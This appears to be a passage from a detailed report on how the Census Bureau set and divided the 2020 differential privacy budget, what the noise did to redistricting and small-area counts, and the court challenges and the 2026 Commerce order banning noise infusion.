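For a county's total population, the final settings are a ρ of 2.56, a level share of 10.9% and a query share of 76.3%. These give a standard deviation of 2.2 people.

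The next table compares how the April and June settings divided the budget for people. The block groups are the program's own groupings of blocks, and the figures are rounded.

| Level | April 2021: share | April 2021: ρ | June 2021: share | June 2021: ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 5% | 0.05 | 3% | 0.06 |
| State | 15% | 0.16 | 35% | 0.90 |
| County | 8% | 0.08 | 11% | 0.28 |
| Tract | 5% | 0.05 | 17% | 0.43 |
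| Block group | 17% | 0.18 | 31% | 0.78 |
| Block | 51% | 0.53 | 4% | 0.10 |

Between April and June, the Bureau more than doubled the total budget but cut the budget for blocks by four fifths. It therefore added more noise to the block measurements, even though it announced a much larger epsilon. Abowd and colleagues explain that the shift improved protection of information about where people live, which depends mainly on the block budget. The Bureau could make this cut because the regrouped blocks made the counts for larger areas more accurate.

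The state row includes a query for total population, even though the Bureau published each state's total exactly. The program splits every state that contains tribal areas into two parts, the tribal areas together and everything else, and has to estimate the population of each. This query received 92% of the state budget, or almost a third of the whole budget for people. It also received nearly half of the increase between April and June. The standard deviation of its noise fell from about three people to about one. That is a small gain for so large a share of the budget, at least for the state-wide tribal total.

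About 60% of the final budget for people went to plain headcounts. Most of the rest went to queries that involve race, in line with users' requests. The query that combines race with Hispanic ethnicity received 47% of the tract budget in June, up from 0.5% in April.

### Counts outside the budget

The Bureau published some counts exactly as enumerated. These invariants are:

- the total population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico;
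- the number of housing units in each block, though not the number of people in them;
- the number and type of occupied group quarters in each block, such as prisons, dormitories and nursing homes, though again not the number of residents.

The state totals determine how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives, and the Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration" for that purpose. The other two counts come from the Bureau's address list. The Bureau gives local governments address counts by block so they can help correct the list during the decade, and it therefore treats those counts as public.

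Publishing an exact count is equivalent to giving it an infinite privacy budget. Abowd and colleagues leave these exact counts, called invariants, out of their accounting, so 19.61 does not include what an attacker could learn from them. Publishing a state's exact population is unlikely to matter to any individual. The exact block counts are more informative, but they describe buildings rather than people.

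Under swapping, the population of each block and its number of adults had also been exact. At the 2019 workshop, Abraham Flaxman of the University of Washington asked why the Bureau did not keep block populations exact again. According to the National Academies, Spence answered that more invariants use up the privacy budget and make other results virtually useless. Leclerc added that they make the guarantee much harder to interpret. He preferred a larger epsilon with a bigger share for total population, which is close to what DSEP chose in 2021.

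### Does so large an epsilon protect anyone?

Steven Ruggles, one of the two critics who compared the reconstruction experiment with chance, argues that such a high epsilon offers little protection. He is right about the formal guarantee, which at an epsilon near 20 no longer usefully limits how confident an attacker can become about a person's data. Leclerc himself said in 2019 that computer scientists who work on formal privacy would consider even 16 extremely large.

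One defence of the overall epsilon is that an attacker who wants a single fact can use only the counts related to it. The U.S. Census Bureau handbook therefore gives separate epsilons of 7.57 for whether a person is of voting age, 10.04 for Hispanic ethnicity and 10.08 for race. But even an epsilon of 10.08, setting δ aside, allows an attacker's confidence about someone's race to rise from 1% to 99.6%, and race was the fact that the reconstruction attack revealed.

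The defence works better for location. Suppose an attacker knows which block group a person lives in and wants to know the block. Moving the person from one block to another in the same group changes only the block counts, which received little of the budget. The handbook gives an epsilon of 3.06 for this case. An attacker who is 10% sure that the person lives in a particular block can then become at most 70% sure, which is a meaningful but not strict limit.

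The Bureau also points to what attackers can do in practice. The risk was much lower than so large an epsilon allows, both in the simulation by Kifer and colleagues and when the Bureau repeated its attack at the settings for the later, more detailed tables. Unlike swapping, the new method also gives every record some protection.

An epsilon of 19.61 therefore gives some protection, but the objection to it does weaken the Bureau's original argument for differential privacy. Leclerc had told DSEP that the mathematical guarantee was "future-proof", whereas older methods had to assume a particular kind of attack. At 19.61 the guarantee still holds against every attacker but rules out very little. The simulation by Kifer and colleagues keeps some of that generality. For the rest, the Bureau has to rely on tests of particular attacks, much as it would with an older method. Differential privacy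 still has the advantage that the Bureau can publish its code and add up the privacy losses from successive releases.

### Risk or accuracy

The record clearly indicates that accuracy requirements determined the final epsilon. DSEP's rule set no upper limit on epsilon. The April figure of 12.2 was the epsilon needed to meet a redistricting target, and the June figure of 19.61 added what was needed to meet other users' requests. The U.S. Census Bureau announcement justifies the increase request by request, but it does not estimate what an attacker could do at 19.61 that would have been impossible at 12.2. Abowd and colleagues do say that DSEP assessed the privacy guarantees as well as the accuracy at its June meetings. Concern about risk also explains why the Bureau refused to publish near-perfect block data and cut the block budget.

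A rule of this kind can still limit the budget if someone decides which needs are legitimate and when they have been met. The redistricting target settled both questions with a number that outsiders could check. Abowd and colleagues report that experts inside and outside the Bureau set further accuracy goals for the later requests, but their paper describes those goals only in general terms, so it is hard to tell whether 19.61 was the lowest epsilon that met them.

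In an experiment after the release, the team raised the ρ for people by 10%, from 2.56 to 2.81, and errors fell by roughly 3%. By the simple formula, that increase raises epsilon by almost one, which multiplies the worst-case odds by about 2.7. Whether the 3% reduction in error justifies the higher odds depends on how closely the actual risk follows the worst case, and the team did not measure the change in risk.

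The budgets for later tables were larger still. The Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, published in 2023, contains the detailed tables on age, race and households. The California Department of Finance's *Differential Privacy and Census Data* lists the settings of the August 2022 demonstration version: a ρ of 3.65 for people, equivalent to an epsilon of 21.97, and a ρ of 6.14 for housing, equivalent to 29.92. DSEP approved the final settings two months later. The Bureau again tuned the settings towards accuracy targets. Its notice about the file's first demonstration version, *Just Released*, told users that their feedback would help set the final budget. This time DSEP also had results from a simulated attack as a check on the settings.

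Detailed DHC-A, a companion file with counts for detailed racial and ethnic groups, followed in September 2023. When the Bureau set the file's budget, it calculated the ρ as 19.776, more than seven times that of the redistricting data. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Papers, Code, and Findings for 2020 Census Data Products* (2024) reports that a new proof has since halved this to 9.888, or an epsilon of about 40, for the same published tables. DSEP had therefore accepted a worst-case bound twice as high as the one the Bureau now calculates. All these files draw on the same people's answers, and the Bureau says that their combined ρ represents the overall protection of the 2020 Census. The epsilon of 19.61 covers only the redistricting data, the first of these files to be released.

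## What the noise did to counts for small places and small groups

DSEP fixed the size of the noise when it set and divided the privacy budget, and the same noise distorts a hamlet's count far more than a town's. If the noise on a population count has a standard deviation of 5 people, the error is at most about 10 people in either direction in 95% of cases. An error of 10 is half the population of a 20-person hamlet, but 0.05% of a town of 20,000.

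Combining areas reduces the relative error, because independent errors partly cancel. A hundred such hamlets have 2,000 residents in total, and the error in their combined count has a standard deviation of 50 people, or 2.5%, compared with 25% for a single hamlet. The TopDown Algorithm reduces the error further by also measuring larger areas directly. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2024) report that errors from the 2020 system were about 25% of the population in urban blocks and 0.31% in counties with fewer than 1,000 people.

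### How the corrections introduce bias

The noise averages out to zero. The bias comes from post-processing, which turns the noisy numbers into a usable table. If a block has no Hispanic residents and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the noisy count is negative about half the time. Changing negative counts to zero raises the average from 0 to about 2.

The counts must also add up, so people added in one place must be subtracted from another. Suppose all 100 Hispanic residents of a 50-block tract live in one block. The program adds noise to each block's count, then finds the closest non-negative counts that still total 100. On average, this shifts seven or eight people from that block's count to the counts of blocks with no Hispanic residents. Repeating the process wouldn't remove the error, because it tends to go in the same direction every time.

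The real program uses more information than this example, including separate measurements for larger areas and for whole racial groups. But it also handles far more zero counts. For the redistricting data, it divides each block's residents into 2,016 combinations of voting age, ethnicity, race and type of housing, and the average block in 2010 had only 28 residents.

### The Bureau's comparison with ordinary census error

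In April 2021 the U.S. Census Bureau reported that the new method's average error was 5 people per county, or 0.04% of the population, and 3 people per block. For comparison, it estimated that the uncertainty already present in the 2010 Census, which missed some people and counted others twice, was 960 people per county and 6 per block.

For county populations, the comparison is convincing. Privacy noise adds to the existing error, but if the two are independent, the total error is roughly the square root of the sum of their squares. Adding an error of 5 to one of 960 this way changes almost nothing, while adding 3 to 6 gives about 6.7, a modest increase.

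However, the comparison covers only total population, not race or age, where the counts are smaller. It covers counties and blocks, which the algorithm measures directly, but not towns or reservations that cut across those units. Averages also hide the worst cases. Swapping had left block populations exact, so the whole error of 3 people per block was new. The figures predate DSEP's changes in June, which the Bureau expected to make counts more accurate for larger areas and less accurate for blocks.

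### Two opposing studies of redistricting

Redistricting received the most outside scrutiny because states must draw electoral districts with nearly equal populations. Most states balance their congressional districts to within one person. Courts are less strict about state legislative districts and generally accept a plan if its largest and smallest districts differ by less than 10%, so each can be about 5% above or below the average.

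*The use of differential privacy for census data* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of demonstration data with the published 2010 figures for voting precincts. The sets had epsilons of 12.2 and 4.5, both lower than the final budget of 19.61, so both had more noise overall. At an epsilon of 12.2, the average precinct's population was off by 18 people, or about 1%. At 4.5, it was off by 33.

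Most of that error was random, but racially mixed precincts tended to lose population and homogeneous ones to gain it, which made the population look more segregated than it was. There were similar patterns by party and turnout, typically of 5 to 15 voters per precinct. A statistical model of these patterns explained only 9 to 12% of the variation in the errors, but a small consistent error can matter more than a large random one. Over 100 precincts, random errors averaging 18 people add up to about 180, while a consistent loss of 10 people per precinct adds up to 1,000. In two congressional districts around Philadelphia, the population changed by an average of 2,151 people, compared with 308 across the 70 congressional districts the team examined.

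Kenny and colleagues suspected that the redistricting target was partly responsible, because it protects the accuracy of the count for the largest racial group, and that group is a smaller share of the population in a mixed precinct. They could not confirm this because the Bureau had not released the noisy counts from before post-processing.

They then used software to draw thousands of possible district maps from the noisy data and checked each map against the original counts. For Pennsylvania, they drew 10,000 congressional maps at an epsilon of 12.2, keeping every district within 0.1% of the average population according to the noisy data. According to the original counts, 9,915 of those maps broke that limit. They concluded that the noise would prevent states from meeting the equal-population standard as courts currently interpret it.

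In *Census TopDown*, Cohen, Duchin and colleagues (2021) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They used 2010 records for Texas that collaborators had reconstructed from the published tables, rather than the Bureau's demonstration data. They ran an early version of the Bureau's program on these records 16 times for each of 20 ways of dividing the budget. The total epsilon was always 10, but only 0.25 to 2 of it went to the levels below the nation.

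Researchers divided Dallas County into 4 districts of about 600,000 people and, separately, into 175 districts of 13,000 to 14,000. With an epsilon of 1 allocated to geographic levels below the nation, population counts for compact small districts had errors in the low hundreds of people. A compact district contains many whole tracts, and the errors of individual blocks largely cancel within each tract. Imaginary districts assembled from scattered blocks usually had much larger errors.

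The team also tested a method that lawyers use to show that racial groups vote differently. The method fits a line through precinct results. The noise flattened that line when tiny precincts counted as much as large ones, but the effect almost vanished when the researchers dropped the tiny precincts or weighted each precinct by its number of votes, which they regard as better practice anyway. They called the evidence reassuring, and Cohen, Duchin and colleagues (2022) reached the same conclusion in a follow-up on nine localities in Texas and Arizona.

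The two teams' conclusions differ more than their measurements, mainly because they applied different tests. Cohen and colleagues asked whether the errors were small enough for districts to remain tolerably balanced. Kenny and colleagues asked whether a map drawn right up to a numerical limit would still meet it under the original counts, and even a tiny error can push such a map over the limit. Noisier data doesn't explain why Kenny and colleagues were more worried. Their error in the Philadelphia districts was 0.3%, while the error Cohen and colleagues found, in the low hundreds, is 1% or 2% of a district of 13,500 people.

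There is also legal disagreement about which counts must show equal populations. If it is the confidential counts, no state can be sure that it has complied. If it is the published counts, as Cohen's group argues, the noise does not affect compliance. Cianfarani and Cohen report that no court has ever had to decide which counts apply.

### Redistricting at the final budget

Kenny and colleagues sent the Bureau an early version of their paper before DSEP raised the budget to 19.61. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, includes a postscript that repeats the tests at the final settings. Errors in existing congressional districts ranged from −2,153 to +2,164 people at an epsilon of 12.2 and from −216 to +319 at the final settings, almost a tenfold improvement. The bias against mixed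 precincts only halved. The team thought no increase in the budget was likely to remove the rest, because it came from the Bureau's decision to optimise accuracy for units such as tracts and not for precincts.

Aloni Cohen, who had worked on the more reassuring study, later studied the question again with Christian Cianfarani. They also used the Bureau's 2010 demonstration data at the final settings, but tested 93 state legislative chambers instead of just Louisiana's state senate, with 100,000 simulated maps for each. They drew districts with populations within 5% of the average in the noisy data. In half of the chambers, at least 40% of the maps broke that limit on the original counts.

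The noise in Louisiana's senate districts was tiny, with a standard deviation of 0.08% of a district's population. If district populations are spread evenly between 5% below and 5% above the average, the noise pushes any one district outside that range about 0.6% of the time. A map fails if even one district does, so with 39 districts about 22% of maps would fail, close to the 23.4% that Cianfarani and Cohen observed.

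A simple remedy is to draw maps to a tighter population limit. None of the 100,000 Louisiana maps drawn to within 4.5% instead of 5% broke the 5% limit. A 4.5% limit also eliminated failures in more than half of the 93 chambers, and a 4% limit did so in 90% of them. These margins may not suit maps that people draw by hand or maps that split precincts, but the result seriously weakens the claim that the noise made fair state legislative maps impossible. It doesn't solve the problem for congressional districts balanced to within one person, a standard that was always more precise than the census itself.

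Cianfarani and Cohen also measured the error in real districts that states drew after the 2010 Census:

| Average district population | Number of districts | 90% of districts had an error of at most | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 8,000 | 104 | 0.47% | 1.68% |
| 8,000–16,000 | 641 | 0.64% | 2.14% |
| 16,000–32,000 | 1,057 | 0.39% | 1.37% |
| 32,000–64,000 | 2,010 | 0.23% | 0.69% |
| 64,000–128,000 | 1,392 | 0.15% | 0.48% |
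| 128,000–256,000 | 1,232 | 0.10% | 0.51% |
| 256,000–512,000 | 216 | 0.06% | 0.41% |
| 512,000 or more | 506 | 0.03% | 0.11% |

The largest error was 301 people, in a district of Rhode Island's lower house. Moves, births and deaths make district populations unequal by far more. Congressional districts drawn from the 2000 Census differed from the average by 613 people at first and by 137,974 ten years later.

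### Majority-Black districts

When a minority makes up close to half of a district's voting-age population, noise in the racial counts can also change whether it appears to be a majority. This matters because plaintiffs who challenge a map under the Voting Rights Act for diluting a minority's votes usually have to draw an alternative map with more districts in which that minority makes up over half of the voting-age population.

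Cianfarani and Cohen used software to draw district maps for Georgia's lower house, then compared the number of majority-Black districts in the noisy and the published 2010 data. When the software ignored race, the number differed in 9% of maps. When it searched for maps with as many majority-Black districts as possible, as plaintiffs do, the number differed in 66%. The noisy data usually showed too many, by about one district on average. These maps contain many districts just over 50% Black, and in districts close to 50% the noisy data overstated the Black margin by an average of 22 people.

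Kenny and colleagues had found an error in the other direction. They simulated 10,000 maps for a school board in East Ramapo, New York, using the data with an epsilon of 12.2. Of the 6,774 maps that had two majority-minority districts according to the 2010 data, 56% appeared to have only one. But they inferred voters' race from names and addresses, and the noise affected those guesses. Cianfarani and Cohen counted voting-age residents directly, which is closer to the usual legal test.

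Neither result isolates the effect of the new method, because swapping had also altered the racial counts in the published 2010 data. The practical risk to plaintiffs also seems limited if they leave a margin. In the eleven alternative maps from a recent Supreme Court case about Alabama, the narrowest Black majority exceeded half of the voting-age population by 256 people, which is more than the largest error in the Georgia simulations, 196.

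The bias against mixed precincts did not carry over to whole districts in Georgia. Across 876,800 simulated districts, the correlation between racial homogeneity and population error was only 0.07.

### Late files, missing tables and impossible blocks

The redistricting studies cover districts with thousands of residents and only a few kinds of counts. The National Academies panel looked at the whole set of 2020 tables and was much more critical. It attributed the late release of the redistricting data to the pandemic, but blamed the later delays mainly on the Bureau's decision to adopt an untested method so late, without a backup plan. The main file on age and households came out in May 2023, almost two years later in the cycle than its 2010 equivalent.

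The new file also contained fewer tables. The number available for single blocks fell from 73 to 36, and the number that went no lower than tracts fell from 28 to 19. The Bureau made its deepest cuts in the files on detailed racial and ethnic groups. In 2010, it published 61 tables for tracts and 10 for counties, covering groups with at least 100 people in an area. For 2020, it planned four, two on people and two on households. In exchange, it lowered the threshold for the tables on people to 22, so more small groups received some data but much less of it. The panel accepted that publishing fewer tables is a reasonable way to protect confidentiality, but objected that the Bureau made most of these cuts without consulting users.

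Some of the published figures were impossible. The TopDown Algorithm adds noise to the counts of people and housing separately and never reconnects them, so the 2020 redistricting data contained blocks with residents but only vacant homes, and blocks with occupied homes but no residents. The average household size calculated from the data was often less than one person. State demographers had pointed out such anomalies in the demonstration data and proposed fixes, but the Bureau didn't adopt them. It advised users to combine blocks, and at least two private companies now offer smoothed versions of the data.

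Tables that link people to their households, such as the number of children in each type of household, suffered for the same reason. The Bureau had to develop another algorithm for most of them, and it published the results only for the nation and the states.

Even the figures that would have helped users judge the quality of local data were too noisy to do so. For each tract, the Bureau published the shares of follow-up responses that came from household members, neighbours and other proxies, and government records. It protected these figures with an epsilon of 3. The three shares should total roughly 100%, but the totals varied widely. The panel saw no plausible way to identify a person from such figures.

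### Reservations and rural places

Small governments are in the weakest position because many have no good alternative to the census. The Bureau's annual household survey is too small to produce reliable figures for them. Their boundaries also fit poorly into the algorithm's hierarchy. A National Academies panel reported that 40% of incorporated places cross tract boundaries and almost 40% of American Indian reservations cross county lines. It found that the Bureau did not fully recognise this problem until users presented comparisons in December 2019.

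The Bureau then began to measure tribal areas separately from the rest of each state. *Making Differential Privacy Work for Census Data Users* (McCartan et al., 2023) describes how the split continues below the state level, so users have to combine two noisy parts to reconstruct a county that contains tribal land.

It is harder to tell how well this worked for the smallest communities. The studies by Cohen's group included Navajo County in Arizona. According to Duchin's slides *Privacy, Census Data, and Arizona Redistricting*, the county has 107,449 residents, 42% of them Native American, and its five county districts average about 21,500 people. We can infer little about a reservation with 80 residents from good results for districts of that size.

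The National Academies cites a 2022 letter in which state demographers raised concerns about bias between rural and urban areas in the demonstration data. It also cites an analysis by New York's representative to the federal-state programme on population estimates, who found the August 2022 demonstration data on age much better than the October 2019 version but still unreliable for areas with few people. The August 2022 data did not yet use the final settings.

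The panel recommended that in 2030 the Bureau publish the exact population of every government unit, however small. That would solve the hamlet problem for total population, but not for race or age, and would add thousands of invariants. The panel didn't estimate how much this would weaken the privacy guarantee.

All of these error measurements use 2010 data because the exact 2020 populations below state level are confidential. Officials who doubt their village's published 2020 population therefore cannot look up how much the noise changed it.

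### The noisy measurements

Researchers thought the problem could be partly solved by using the counts from after the Bureau added noise but before it corrected them. These counts include negative numbers and do not add up to consistent totals, but they are unbiased and the size of their noise is public, so a user can calculate a margin of error. Publishing them would not use any more of the privacy budget, which already covers them. A group of 62 researchers wrote to the Bureau in August 2021 to ask for these counts.

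The Bureau refused at first, and it deleted the measurements behind the demonstration data it released that month. In April 2023 it published measurements from a new run on the 2010 data, and it later did the same for the 2020 redistricting data and the main file on age and households.

Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, used the 2010 files to separate the effects of noise and post-processing. They subtracted the noisy measurement for each area from the finished count and averaged the differences over thousands of areas. Because the noise averages zero, the remaining difference is bias from post-processing. This let them estimate errors in racial counts relative to the confidential enumeration instead of the swapped tables.

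The study found almost no average bias in either the new method or swapping, and errors of roughly similar size in both. The errors were generally no larger than those from undercounting and missing answers, but in areas with few people they could be large relative to the population. Hispanic and multiracial counts were the least accurate. The result doesn't contradict the earlier finding about mixed precincts, because opposite biases in different kinds of places can cancel out in an average over thousands of areas. It is evidence against the idea that the new method made racial data much worse than before.

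The raw measurements were too noisy to use directly. Post-processing introduces bias, but it also makes the counts more accurate by combining information from different levels to remove much of the noise. Analysts can use the raw measurements if they model the error, which is realistic for a university department but much less so for a village clerk.

In *Noisy Measurements Are Important*, Abowd (2023) argues that the design of the tables matters more than access to these files. If the redistricting tables contained less detail, the Bureau could take fewer noisy measurements, avoid post-processing bias and publish a margin of error with each count. The National Academies panel also thought that less racial detail could have significantly improved privacy without making the redistricting data less useful. But federal agencies, state legislatures and the political parties would all have had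 to agree, and the Bureau had started too late to ask them.

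## Who had the authority to decide, from 2018 to the 2026 ban

Congress gives authority over the census to the Secretary of Commerce, who leaves most of the work to the Census Bureau. The Bureau let DSEP choose the 2020 privacy budget. Opponents twice asked federal judges to overrule DSEP's choice, but the first challenge came too early and the second too late. In June 2026 the Secretary took back the decision and banned the method in a short internal order.

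### A committee with delegated power

DSEP sets the Bureau's policy on confidentiality and the handling of personal data, for both surveys and the census. Its members are unelected senior executives of the Bureau, and no statute mentions the committee.

Title 13 directs the Secretary to take the census "in such form and content as he may determine", a phrase the government's lawyers quote in a recent brief, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues' *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*. Title 13 also allows the Secretary to delegate these functions to the department's employees and requires the Bureau's director to follow the Secretary's orders. The Secretary can take back a delegated power, so DSEP could set the budget only as long as no Secretary wanted to set it instead.

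For more than seven years none did. The Bureau announced its decision to use differential privacy in December 2018, during the first Trump administration, as The Center Square, a news service, points out. DSEP set the privacy budget for the redistricting data in June 2021, under President Biden. Section 9 of Title 13, which forbids the Bureau to publish identifiable answers, bound both the committee and the Secretary, but it does not specify how small epsilon must be.

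DSEP raised the privacy budget in June 2021 largely to meet data users' requests, but those users had no vote on the committee and no right of appeal. When an agency makes a regulation, it normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and answer the significant ones, and a court can strike the regulation down if it doesn't. DSEP set the budget by internal decision, so a state that disliked the result could only complain to Congress or sue.

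### Alabama sues before the data exist

Alabama sued on 10 March 2021, together with Robert Aderholt, one of its Republican members of Congress, and two voters. The Bureau had postponed the redistricting data from the legal deadline of 31 March to the end of September. The plaintiffs asked the court to enforce the deadline and to forbid differential privacy.

Alabama argued that Title 13 entitles states to "tabulations of population" and that counts the Bureau has deliberately altered are not tabulations. It also argued that wrong counts would lead to unequal districts and dilute some people's votes, and that the Bureau had acted arbitrarily. It relied partly on section 209 of a 1997 appropriations act, which lets people harmed by an unlawful statistical method in the census sue before a three-judge court and appeal directly to the Supreme Court. Sixteen other states supported the suit.

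The Bureau's main witness was John Abowd, then its chief scientist, and the affidavits with the re-identification rates of 17% and 58% come from this case. The Bureau argued that swapping no longer satisfied section 9. It pointed out that it published state populations exactly, so the noise could not affect any state's number of seats in Congress. It also argued that section 209 did not apply, because that section concerns methods of determining the population and the noise protects counts the Bureau has already determined. Finally, it warned that a ban would force it to build a replacement and delay the data by several more months, which would have worsened the problem behind Alabama's first complaint.

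On 29 June 2021, the three judges refused to order earlier publication and found the challenge to differential privacy premature. Nobody outside the Bureau had seen the redistricting data, and the plaintiffs' evidence of harm came from demonstration data with smaller privacy budgets. DSEP had announced the final settings less than three weeks before the ruling. The judges did not decide whether a noisy count is a tabulation, or whether section 9 requires protection as strong as the Bureau had adopted.

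The Bureau published the data on 12 August, and Alabama dropped the case in September. The ruling was reasonable on the evidence available, but it meant that challengers could prove harm only after the data were published. By then the states needed the data to draw districts, and a court order to replace the data would have done the most damage.

### A second suit, five weeks too late

America First Legal, a law firm co-founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, filed the next challenge in Tampa, Florida, on 15 September 2025 for two local Republican groups and their presidents. Congressman Byron Donalds joined them in November. According to Loyola Law School's online case file, *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, the suit contested differential privacy and group quarters imputation, the Bureau's way of estimating how many people live in a dormitory or nursing home that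 hasn't supplied a usable count.

The firm alleged that the two methods had deprived Florida of two seats in Congress. Differential privacy cannot have reduced Florida's seats, because the Bureau added no noise to state totals. The imputation added 16,500 people to Florida's count. Cory McCartan, a statistician who analysed the data for the suit's opponents, found that removing all of those people would not have changed any state's number of seats.

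The Commerce Department, as the defendant, filed its *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* in December 2025, less than six months before it banned one of the two methods itself. The two positions are compatible, because a department can refuse to reopen a finished census and still want to run the next one differently.

On 3 February 2026 the court dismissed the suit because it was filed too late, without deciding whether either method was lawful. Claims under section 209 expire after four years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Opinion & Order* (2026). That period began on 26 April 2021, when the Bureau released the state totals, or at the latest on 12 August 2021, when it released the redistricting data. Even counting from the later date, the plaintiffs filed 34 days late.

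The court allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint. The University of South Florida College Republicans' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) no longer listed differential privacy among its claims, The Center Square reported. It challenged the Bureau's use of imputation in general and asked for a nationwide recount that would contact 18.8 million allegedly omitted people directly. The government replied that imputation adds people to the count and so cannot cause an undercount.

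On 7 July 2026 the court dismissed this version too, this time for good. It found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, because they had not shown an injury that the defendants caused and a court could repair, and that their claims would have been too late even if they had standing. The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court. In October Sauer and colleagues, on behalf of the government, asked the justices to uphold the dismissal. The Supreme Court's docket, *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Howard W. Lutnick* (2026), listed the case for the justices' private conference of 13 November and showed no decision by 28 November.

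The appeal concerns imputation, standing and timing, so it will not settle whether differential privacy was lawful. Between August 2021 and August 2025, a plaintiff could have challenged the published data under section 209 without being too early or too late, but Alabama gave up its challenge at the start of that period and America First Legal sued after it ended.

### The order of 4 June 2026

Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick could impose the 2026 ban without going to court because it was an internal Department of Commerce instruction. The instruction, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also known as Department Administrative Order 216-26, applies to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces gross domestic product figures. It covers everything the two agencies publish, with a few exceptions such as commissioned work that uses no protected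 data.

The order lists general statutes as its legal authority. They allow the head of a department to regulate its business and delegate tasks, and they put the Secretary of Commerce in charge of the department's bureaus and statistics. The order does not list Title 13 as a source of authority, but cites it to define which products the order covers and as one of the confidentiality laws that the agencies must obey. Another clause bars reading the order in conflict with any statute, so section 9 of Title 13 still applies in full.

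Under the half-page policy, the department will aim "as a primary objective" to give the public accurate and objective information, while balancing accuracy against confidentiality and relevance for each product. The preferred form of protection is coarsening, or publishing less detail. Agencies may suppress (withhold) figures only as a last resort, where a law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would "substantially defeat the accuracy or usability" of the product. They may not use noise infusion at all.

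The order defines noise infusion as modifying a dataset by adding random values to some entries. This definition clearly covers differential privacy but may not cover other methods. The Census Bureau's guidance, *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, last revised on 17 August 2026, counts two of them, record swapping and synthetic data, as noise. Michael Lachanski, a deputy director of the Bureau, told a statisticians' conference in Boston on 2 August that swapping counts because it changes the values in protected records, and because the academic literature and the Bureau had long classed it as noise infusion. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, gives the fullest account of that session.

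The ban therefore also covers swapping, the method used in the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses. Critics wanted the Bureau to drop differential privacy and return to swapping, but it can now use neither. The table shows what each method might do to a true count of 7, and each method's current status.

| Method | What users might see | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsening into a range | "5 to 9" | Preferred |
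| Suppression | A blank | Last resort |
| Rounding up or down at random | 5 or 10 | Allowed with DSEP's approval for each product, but not in the 2030 Census |
| Adding random noise | 6, or perhaps 9 | Banned |
| Swapping households between areas | 7, but perhaps not the same seven people | Banned |
| Synthetic records as the final protection | A count of artificial people | Banned |

Random rounding, in the third row, is hard to classify as either coarsening or added noise. Suppose an office rounds 7 down to 5 with a probability of 60% and up to 10 with a probability of 40%. The published figure is right on average but random in any one case, as is a count with noise added. The Bureau nonetheless classes random rounding as coarsening, and DSEP, the committee that once set epsilon for the whole census, keeps the power to approve it for each product.

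Before an agency publishes any product, its director must also work with the department's Office of the General Counsel to evaluate the laws that apply to it. The Data Foundation, a non-partisan research group in Washington, expects this step to determine much of the order's practical effect, according to its explainer *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* (2026). In July it was still unclear whether the lawyers would clear a product once or review every release. Either way, department lawyers now take part in a judgement that the Bureau used to make internally.

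### What has happened to the statistics

The order applies only to new products. The 2020 Census tables stay as they are, and the Bureau may keep using internal files that already contain noise as long as it adds no more. Researchers who publish under their own names, with a disclaimer, can still use other methods.

Acting Director George Cook and his colleagues said in Boston that the Bureau would not discontinue any product because of the order. However, *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), a summary by the Association of Public Data Users, reported in August that the Bureau had indefinitely delayed the American Community Survey's one-year estimates for 2025, which users would normally have expected in September. This annual household survey, which fills the gaps between censuses, relied partly on synthetic values for sensitive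 characteristics. The summary also predicted that the order would begin to affect the five-year estimates this year. According to the Bureau's guidance, the survey will move to permitted methods gradually and comply fully by 2029.

Most economic indicators already rely on suppression, so the ban will not change them. The Bureau is looking for a new method for County Business Patterns, its local statistics on employers. The department wrote the ban without exceptions for any statistical product, but a set of statistics on jobs and workers will keep its noise for now. It uses state records, and about a dozen states require noise in their data-sharing agreements.

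The Bureau plans to release new demonstration data for the 2030 Census in mid-2027 and to use the public's comments when making decisions in 2028. It acknowledges that census data are the hardest to protect and that coarsening and suppression can reduce detail, especially for small areas and groups.

Race data could shrink the most. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), an August commentary by health policy researchers, warned of losses in the statistics they depend on. Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census* reported that in September the administration proposed removing the questions on race and ethnicity from the 2030 Census and leaving noncitizens without green cards out of the count. APDU says the order is already being used to justify removing demographic questions, though the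 order doesn't require that. If the administration goes ahead, the 2030 Census will not produce the racial counts that took up so much of the 2020 privacy budget.

### The case for accuracy

In Boston, Cook described the order as a "fairly blunt statement" that the Bureau will publish more or less what it has collected. The most persuasive argument for the order is that readers can see when a count has been replaced by a range or left blank, but not when noise has changed it. A range of 20 to 29 is vague but true, while a noisy figure of 23 looks exact even if the true count is 27. Bureau leaders made this point at the conference, and the Data Foundation, which takes no position on the order, agrees that not publishing altered values is a real virtue.

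A commenter on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog noted that the 2020 tables for Kiryas Joel, a village of Hasidic Jews in New York State, show 17 Native American residents who reported a single race and were not Hispanic. The commenter doubted that these residents exist but could not tell whether the figure came from noise, a data entry error or 17 real people. Aaronson conceded that differential privacy can produce absurd-looking results and that its supporters should explain this better.

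The argument is weaker if accuracy means closeness to the truth. Rounding to the nearest ten produces errors with a standard deviation of about 2.9 people, compared with 2.2 for the noise on a county's total population in the final 2020 settings. Rounding error never exceeds 5, whereas the noise exceeds 5 about 2% of the time, but the typical rounded figure would be further from the truth. APDU also argues, in general terms, that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding. The order contains no target or measure of accuracy for testing the claim, unlike the five-percentage-point rule that the Bureau used for redistricting.

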